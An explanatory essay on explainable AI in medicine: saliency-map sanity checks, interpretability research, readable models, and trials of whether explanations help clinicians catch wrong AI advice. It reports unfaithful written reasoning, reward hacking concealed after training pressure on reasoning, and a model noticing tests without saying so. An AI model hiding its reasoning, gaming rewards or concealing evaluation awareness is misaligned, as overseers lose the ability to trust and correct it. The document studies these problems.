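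It could also have reported that there would have been no alert if her lactate had been normal. Both statements are true, and which one the nurse sees depends on how the designers measure the size of a change and which inputs they allow to vary. For a brain scan, the smallest change that removes a flag may be a faint pattern of pixels that no radiologist would notice, so the designers have to restrict the search to images that look like real scans.

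"There would have been no alert if the committee had chosen a threshold of 65%" is an equally true counterfactual, but a program that varies only the patient's data will never produce it.

### Heat maps and the randomisation test

A saliency map colours an image to show which parts affected the output. The simplest kind shows how much the score would change if each pixel were made slightly brighter on its own. In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist might see a warm-coloured patch over the region that led the model to flag the scan.

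The patch would show where the model found something but not what it found. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) shows two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look much alike. A patch on a brain scan could likewise mean that the model had responded to blood, a harmless calcium deposit or a scanner artefact.

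A map can also fail to reflect the model at all. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A model stores what it has learned in its weights, so a faithful map should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. The paper illustrates this with the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its gradient explanation is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so new weights give a new explanation. The team randomised the weights of real networks all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time. In a second test, they compared maps from models trained on correct labels with maps from those trained on shuffled labels.

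Some maps barely changed, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the model's weights or training data. Their maps tend to trace the edges of objects, which are in the image regardless of what the model has learned.

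*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that this result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it, so their similarity proves little about the method. The researchers built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate models to predict one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model was trained to predict, and passed. A method's result on one set of images therefore doesn't establish whether it will work on brain scans.

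Newer methods share the broader problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper collects similar false positives from AI research, where attribution and several methods that examine a model's internals produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It attributes many of them to having too little information to choose between incompatible explanations that fit the same behaviour equally well. Among other remedies, it proposes running every explanation method on a randomised copy of the model and reporting how far the real result differs from the randomised one. The vendor of a bleed detector could do this with its saliency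 maps and give hospitals the results.

### Reasons that a model writes out

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. A doctor can read this text without training in statistics, and the text can affect the answer because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones. But the text is also model output, and it may leave out factors that influenced the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave ordinary-sounding arguments for the answer.

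Training can make such omissions more common. Google penalized reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task as intended. In one training run, the penalty accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning as well, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. According to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If that 26% increase tracks the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

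When Google hid the reasoning from the grading process in a comparable run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. But the mechanism doesn't seem specific to Google. If a vendor trained a diagnostic model on doctors' ratings of its written reasons, the model could learn to produce reasons that doctors rate highly, whether or not those reasons matched the basis of its diagnoses.

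### Tracing the steps inside a network

Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break these activations into features, which are patterns a person can name, and to trace the circuits through which features affect each other and the output. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off part of it and checking whether the output changes.

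A complete circuit for the brain-bleed flag would be the fullest possible computational explanation. It might show that one group of features responds to bright tissue, another detects whether the two halves of the brain match, and the flag depends on both.

Research on large models has so far fallen well short of this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the logic of the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders and found that the usual automatic scores did not separate trained networks from random ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that in many settings where sparse autoencoders had seemed to help researchers detect concepts, they did not beat stronger baselines. Switching off parts of a network can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which other pathways compensate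 for the missing part, so a component that the network normally uses can look irrelevant.

In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed direction. The team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them and describing how the parts interact. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a complete account proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He adds that this work is urgent because Anthropic needs to investigate incidents in which its models misbehaved, and because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar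 move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Translating internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The more information the description preserves, the better the reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Anthropic now uses such tools in its production monitors, although Lindsey writes that they are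 not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Some researchers still pursue the larger aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. He found that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an older image model were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He calls his argument a working hypothesis. If it holds for medical images, a modern bleed detector may be easier to trace than the work on large language models suggests, though the hospital would still need the vendor to do the tracing or provide access to the model.

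### What the radiologist would still not know

Suppose all these methods worked perfectly in the brain-bleed case. The radiologist has an accurate heat map, a similar scan that the software would not have flagged, and a complete trace of the network. The radiologist would still not know:

- whether there is blood in this patient's brain
- how often flags like this one turn out to be right at this hospital
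- why the hospital chose this alert threshold, and how many missed bleeds it was prepared to accept
- whether a colleague has already looked at the flag and dismissed it.

A good heat map might draw clinicians' attention to the right spot and so help them judge whether blood is present. Researchers have tested experimentally whether explanations help clinicians in this way.

### Models simple enough to read

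Rudin goes further and recommends that high-stakes decisions rely on models people can read directly. She argues that if a simple explanation always agreed with a complicated model, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which.

Rudin wants a person to be able to follow each step from a model's inputs to its result, a property that Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) call simulatability in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*. The 2HELPS2B score, which Rudin helped to develop, has this property. It uses a recording of the brain's electrical activity to estimate the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure. Aaron Struck and colleagues presented it in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*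 (2017). A doctor gives two points for short bursts of a certain rhythm and one point for each of five other findings, including an earlier seizure. Zero points mean a risk of about 5%, three points mean 50%, and five points mean 88%. A doctor can do the sum from memory, and anyone who reviews the case later can repeat it.

A simple model is its own explanation, so faithfulness isn't an issue. Rudin argues that simple models often lose little or no accuracy compared with complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age, diagnoses and test results. Deterioration alerts mostly use data of this kind, so their developers should arguably have to show that a complicated model performs better than a simple one before a hospital accepts it.

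Rudin's argument is weaker for brain scans, because no short list of points can turn millions of pixels into a diagnosis. She and her colleagues have built networks that compare parts of a new image with examples from the training data, so that a user can see which earlier case a region resembles. These comparisons are easier to question than a heat map, but a neural network still calculates the resemblance.

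### A rationale that is the derivation

Another approach uses a language model but has a different program make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that researchers at Stanford and other institutions built to decide whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria and the patient's record into logical conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision.

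Suppose a trial admits patients who have stage IV cancer, adequate kidney function and no previous treatment with a certain drug. A patient's record shows stage III cancer, contains no kidney test and does not mention the drug. Hospital policy is to treat an unmentioned drug as one the patient has not taken. VERDICT would mark the cancer stage as observed, the drug history as imputed under the policy, and the kidney function as unresolved. The solver would find the patient ineligible, and a second calculation would identify progression to stage IV as the smallest change that reverses the result. If the cancer did progress to stage IV, VERDICT would find the patient eligible and list adequate kidney function as an assumption.

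The paper uses this last step to test faithfulness. Researchers change the conditions in the patient's case that a system named as decisive, then check whether the decision changes. A language model that rejects a patient "because of kidney function" fails if it still rejects the patient after the kidney result improves. VERDICT always passes when the researchers make the change in its logical representation, because its stated reasons come from the calculation that produced the decision.

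The researchers compared VERDICT with systems that use only language models and systems that combine them with solvers, using 552 patient–trial pairs from one benchmark and 363 from another. VERDICT was the most accurate, applied policies with perfect consistency and did better on the faithfulness test. Clinicians also preferred its rationales. The accuracy result is more convincing on the smaller benchmark, which has official eligibility judgments. On the larger one, the researchers treated answers from a panel of five GPT-5 judges as correct and had a clinician check a subset, so the accuracy score partly measures agreement with another language model.

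The paper defines accountability as people's ability to examine, justify and contest a decision. Bovens's definition also requires an actor with an obligation to a forum. VERDICT can supply unusually good information for answerability, including that a policy rather than a test result filled a gap in the record. Someone at the hospital would still have to answer for adopting the policy.

The guarantee also covers only the steps after the translation. If the language model misreads the patient's record, the solver will reason correctly from a false premise, although a reviewer can trace the premise back to the source text. The same would be true of a false premise supplied by a person. A hospital could use a solver to check whether a patient meets the conditions for t-PA, such as the time since symptoms began and the absence of blood on the scan. In the brain-bleed case, the solver would have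 taken "no blood" from the radiologist's report as an observed fact and correctly derived that the patient met that condition.

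## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

Hospitals that show clinicians an explanation alongside a model's output usually hope the clinicians will notice bad reasons and reject the advice. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice, with and without an explanation.

### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

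The participants completed the first two cases without AI and got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. In the next six cases they also saw an AI model's ratings. Three cases came with ratings from a reasonably accurate model and three with ratings from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants who also saw heat maps laid over the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for this model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Anyone who read such a map as intended could see that the model's rating was not based on the lungs.

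HealthDay (2023) reports how far accuracy moved from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points:

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (calculated from unrounded figures), about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The improvement was not statistically significant. According to The Hospitalist, the biased advice mainly led clinicians to diagnose conditions their patients did not have. Jabbour told the outlet that her team had expected participants to notice such obvious explanations and stop relying on the model.

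The study was a web survey with a younger than average sample and no real patients, so participants may have taken less care than they would on a ward. But few faults in real products would be as easy to see as a pneumonia model highlighting bones.

In a study covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, adding saliency maps to AI predictions did little to improve the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

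### The pull of wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The size of the drop may not carry over to clinics, because few commercial products would start with a perfect run and then err on 30% of cases. But experience clearly helped, though it did not fully protect radiologists from wrong advice.

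Teaching physicians about the weaknesses of AI is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

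Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who got error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who got the planted errors averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Since half of the second group's recommendations were sound, the gap on the faulty cases alone was probably nearer 28 points. However, nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and only the harm is automation bias. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and reports that wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

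### Explanations in words

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which clinicians may find easier to evaluate than a heat map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a much more favourable result than the heat-map studies. They gave 101 US radiologists, averaging 13.6 years of medical experience, 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone, and three groups saw GPT-4's advice in different formats.

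| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first |
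| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The paper concludes that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists repeated the model's wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the answer alone. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its steps, so the group shown those steps received better advice. Among cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or wrong across the formats, the reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this comparison drops the cases in which the advice could make the most difference. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

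Together, the figures suggest that the reasoning mostly helped radiologists accept correct diagnoses rather than catch mistakes. That would still be a benefit. In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist rejected a correct flag, and a few sentences about what the software had found might have prompted a second look. The five-item list suggests that formats that look cautious can mislead. Doctors list possible diagnoses partly to avoid fixing on one too early, yet the radiologists who saw the list agreed with the model's wrong first choice more than twice as often as the others.

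*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with other kinds. In the study, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three diagnoses. An image model suggested a diagnosis and was right about 79% of the time. Each group saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

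Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was smallest with the written explanations, at 17.7 points. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. Their average was highest in that condition, but not significantly higher than with the written explanations.

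Wrong suggestions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and the paper attributes this to their expertise. Their low accuracy without the suggestions may account for much of it. If physicians would have been right in only 11 or 12 of 100 cases, wrong advice can make only those 11 or 12 answers wrong. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician follows bad advice by replacing a wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one. The comparison with 320 medical students is somewhat better evidence for expertise, since the students did the same task and relied more on the AI.

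### How an explanation can raise accuracy and hide mistakes

Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The results show why average accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch mistakes, but they don't show how clinicians behave, because the participants had no medical background.

When the model was right, its prediction alone improved accuracy by 8.6 points, and a written explanation improved it by 13.4. When the model was wrong, the prediction alone reduced accuracy by 14.6 points, and the written explanation reduced it by 21.1. Adding the explanation was therefore worth 4.8 points on the images the model got right and cost 6.5 points on those it got wrong. Each participant saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones, so the average effect was

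$$\tfrac{10}{12}\times 4.8-\tfrac{2}{12}\times 6.5\approx 2.9 \text{ points.}$$

The explanation made people more accurate overall but more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for other models, the explanation would raise average accuracy with any model that is right more than about 58% of the time. A hospital that judged the explanation by average accuracy would count it as a success and have no reason to suspect that staff were missing more of the model's mistakes.

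Anything else that makes people more inclined to agree with a model also improves results on average if the model is usually right, even if it doesn't help anyone tell good advice from bad. Both experiments with written explanations used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. If today's models make fewer mistakes, agreeing with them will look even better on average, and clinicians will get less practice at disagreeing.

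### Why people miss a visible flaw

Clinicians may not read the explanation. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 online participants predicted whether university students would drop out. None reported a job that made them experts in student support. They made a first choice, saw an AI suggestion that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each input, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

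The researchers hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option in one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. The case was the easiest in the set, and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read on. Across all the cases, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

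If clinicians behave like the participants in the lay experiment, they will pay the least attention to an explanation when they and the software make the same mistake. Suppose a radiologist and the software both miss a bleed. The radiologist has no disagreement to resolve, and a heat map may have nothing to highlight. The experiment can't establish that this happens in hospitals, but a radiologist with a long queue of scans has an obvious reason to move on to the next one.

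When participants disagreed with the AI, their odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. But they did not distinguish well between right and wrong advice. Across all formats, they switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Among people with no previous experience of AI who read text explanations, the rates were nearly equal, at 76.7% and 73.3%.

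Clinicians may also notice the flaw and defer to the model anyway. In a study of paediatric care by McCradden and colleagues, many participants overlooked contradictions between explanations. When an explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some said "the model must know something I don't". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) use this remark in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a conceptual paper with no new experiment, to illustrate a wider argument about the reasoning that language models display.

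Some argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a program seem like a thinking colleague. People defer to such a colleague when they also believe that the colleague knows more than they do, and many users already believe this about AI. The phrases then make the advice look like an expert's considered judgement, even if they don't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. On this view, accurate explanations would not solve the problem either, because users may still accept a wrong answer after reading how the model reached it.

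Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should discourage people from asking models for reasons. The evidence on clinicians doesn't support going that far. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were no more likely to repeat its wrong diagnoses than those who saw only its answer, and they were more accurate overall. The argument fits the studies of laypeople better, and it may also fit clinicians working outside their specialty.

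### Explanations that clinicians can check

Eye-care referrals are an example of work at the edge of a specialty. In *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how 87 optometrists, who provide routine eye care, decided whether to refer patients urgently for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The researchers report that the optometrists reached 60% accuracy with the AI, while the AI alone reached 80%.

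One study tested explanations built into the model and explanations that another method generated afterwards. Both types moved optometrists' answers closer to the AI's, and those generated afterwards made optometrists more likely to follow wrong recommendations. Even when a model is simple enough to read, its user has to know enough about the disease to see which step is wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check independently. A radiologist can look for blood at the spot the software marked, but an optometrist cannot directly check a forecast that a patient needs urgent treatment, nor can a nurse directly check a deterioration alert. If an explanation cites a blood test, the nurse can confirm the result, but not whether the model was right to give it so much weight.

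An eye-tracking experiment supports the idea that checking matters. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, participants judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with advice from an AI that was right on 18 images and wrong on six. Explanations that participants could verify against the image encouraged them to examine the evidence. But the same six images always carried the wrong advice, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of difficult images. A person can also examine the right area and still accept wrong advice.

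*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a clinical study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces, also suggests that explanations can help clinicians catch wrong advice. Some participants saw which parts of the face the model had used, while others saw only the prediction. When the prediction was wrong, average confidence fell by 0.154 on the study's scale with the explanation and by 0.056 without it. When the prediction was right, confidence rose more with the explanation. A useful explanation should produce this pattern, although the uncertainty in the figures was large. Xu and colleagues also found that written explanations made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, even when the AI was wrong.

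A doctor who becomes less confident might order another test or ask a colleague, but most of these experiments didn't allow that. Explanations may therefore help somewhat more in practice than the accuracy figures suggest, at least when doctors have time to act on a doubt.

Physicians can also check the AI's advice against their own knowledge. Xu told Zewe that a clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind can test the AI's reasons against their training, whereas a layperson uses the same reasons to form an opinion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that a higher level of training strongly protected against automation bias in a small simulation with 20 radiology residents. But the experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still got most of the misleading cases wrong.

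### Deciding first, and seeing a warning

Hospitals can also change when clinicians see the advice. Xu and colleagues had some participants enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion and showed others the suggestion first. They called participants "deferential" if they were correct only on images where the AI was right. Seeing the suggestion first increased the share of physicians who were deferential. The increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the AI gave written explanations.

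Final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the result is not the clear evidence for clinicians deciding first that the paper takes it to be. The measure of deference is also flawed because, among the cases where the AI was wrong, it counts people who would have made a mistake anyway. This probably describes many of the physicians, since baseline accuracy was 11.5%.

Two other experiments, both cited by Spillner and colleagues, give somewhat better support for having people decide before they see the AI's advice. In a 2022 medical-imaging study by Fogliato and colleagues, participants agreed with the AI less often if they had first made their own judgement. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, designs that forced people to think, including deciding first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked those designs less.

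Deciding first could also make people too attached to their own answer. In the drop-out experiment, participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it. Similarly, a radiologist who has already written "no bleeding" may find it harder to take a correct flag seriously. Ignoring good advice can also make decisions worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomized trial in which about 25 of 50 physicians had access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Still, a radiologist's early answer is useful evidence afterwards, because it shows what they thought before the software could influence them.

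A warning about the advice has produced the clearest improvement among physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green signal. Each rating was the average of judgements from three language models from different families.

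The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point gap in the earlier trial with planted errors, though the two trials used different models and physicians. The warnings showed physicians where to look harder, which most explanations leave them to work out, but did not explain how ChatGPT had reached its answer.

Because the physicians saw both warnings together, the trial can't show how much each contributed. The case-by-case signal probably accounted for most of the effect, since the benchmark figure is the same for every case and can't identify a particular error. That signal is closer to a second opinion than to an error rate. It may work less well on natural mistakes than on planted ones, because language models that learned from similar material may make the same mistakes and rate a wrong answer as reliable.

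Trials in real clinics are rarer, and they can't ethically plant errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers checked whether physicians had copied a chatbot's content into their clinical notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, which suggests that physicians had not adopted its text wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake. A hospital could test this without planting errors by showing explanations with a random half of its deterioration alerts, then comparing, for each half, how often staff dismissed alerts that proved false and how often they dismissed alerts that proved true.

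## Whether a doctor must understand a model to answer for using it

A doctor might need an explanation of a model's output to answer for a decision, even if the explanation doesn't make the doctor more accurate. A patient who asks why she received a drug wants reasons, and "the software recommended it" sounds like a refusal to give any. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one (*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, 2025).

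### The argument for requiring an explanation

The argument has four steps:

1. A doctor who answers for a decision has to give reasons for it.
2. If an AI output influenced the decision, that output is among the reasons.
3. A doctor who doesn't know why the model produced the output can't defend it when someone challenges it.
4. A doctor who relies on an unexplained output therefore can't fully answer for the decision.

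In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) defends the Explanation View, which holds that clinicians may use an opaque model's output only if they can get an explanation of why the model produced it. Under the rival Validation View, the model only needs to have passed the kind of safety and reliability tests required of drugs and devices.

Holm's main reason is that doctors and patients should make many decisions together. *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (Bjerring and Busch, 2020) gives the example of an opaque system that ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her how accurate the system is and what side effects to expect, but not why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that a doctor may sometimes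 defer to a validated system, but not when the patient should share in the decision.

The woman clearly deserves a better answer than an accuracy figure, but she may not need an explanation of how the model computed its output. She would probably ask how women like her fared after each operation, which a clinical trial could show, and what in her own case makes a smaller operation risky. Feature attribution can't answer the second question because it describes the model rather than her cancer.

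### Errors that no doctor would expect

Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, give a different argument for the third step. They distinguish first-order evidence, such as seeing that it is raining, from higher-order evidence, such as hearing from a friend that it has rained. In the brain-bleed case, the scan is first-order evidence and the software's flag is higher-order evidence. Two radiologists who disagree can point to parts of the scan and argue about them, but a radiologist who disagrees with an opaque program can judge its answer only by its past success rate. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens had raised this problem in 2020.

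Suppose the software is right in 95% of cases and the radiologist in 85%. When they disagree about a scan, the radiologist needs to know which of them is more likely to be wrong about that scan, and overall accuracy is not enough to tell, because the two make different mistakes. Radiologists know a lot about when their own judgement is weak, such as when they are tired, the scanner is new to them or the case is not a textbook one. They have no comparable knowledge of the software, because its errors can be strange. An image classifier once identified a dragonfly as a manhole cover with 99% probability. A scan that looks easy to a radiologist may be very hard for the software, with no sign of this in the output. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the radiologist has no rational way to resolve the disagreement.

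That seems too strong. A hospital can count strange errors even if nobody can predict a particular one. It could collect past cases in which the software flagged a bleed and the radiologist saw none, then check how many of those patients were bleeding. The result would include the strange errors, provided the scanners and patients stayed similar. It wouldn't identify which flags were right, but doctors often have to act on probabilities of this kind. Without such a count, the radiologist is in the position that Herrmann and colleagues describe.

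They also suggest reconsidering whether the doctor, as the end user, should bear ultimate responsibility for countering the system's errors, because strange errors limit what explanations can achieve. If a doctor can't fully answer for an unexplained output, the remedy could be to explain the output better or to expect less of the doctor.

### Responsibility gaps

Expecting less of the doctor could leave nobody to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). When a machine keeps learning, its manufacturer and operator may be unable to predict its behavior and so lack the control that would make it fair to blame them. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) that opaque medical AI creates such gaps.

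Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. One objection is that a doctor who met the clinical standard of care did nothing wrong, so there is no gap in responsibility to fill. Lang and colleagues answer that this assumes the standard is morally good enough. They admit that their example, a radiologist who defers to an AI system, is simpler than real practice, where committees of experts often make high-risk decisions.

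Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) reach a similar conclusion by considering strange errors, which expose patients to risks that nobody could have anticipated. They infer that harm can occur without anyone being to blame.

But someone can still be accountable when no one is to blame, as the example of the committee and its alert threshold showed. The people who bought software that makes strange errors, and those who decided how closely staff would check it, can give reasons for their choices without knowing how the model computes its scores.

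### Drugs, guidelines and evidence of reliability

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London rejects the third step. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it's still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors could nevertheless justify prescribing either drug by pointing to evidence that it helped.

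London also warns that a convincing theory can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed this to be false. He therefore asks for evidence that a model is accurate and reliable, and thinks less accurate models put patients at risk. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes him as writing that without assurance of offsetting benefits, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

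Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that people are justified in believing a model's results if a reliable process produced them. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that this requires more than a high test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but it would fail the standard because experts have no reason to think that faces reveal criminality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Durán and Jongsma's paper also distinguishes believing an output from treating it as a sufficient reason to act. A doctor could accept that a recommended dose is probably right and still ask whether this patient would want the treatment.

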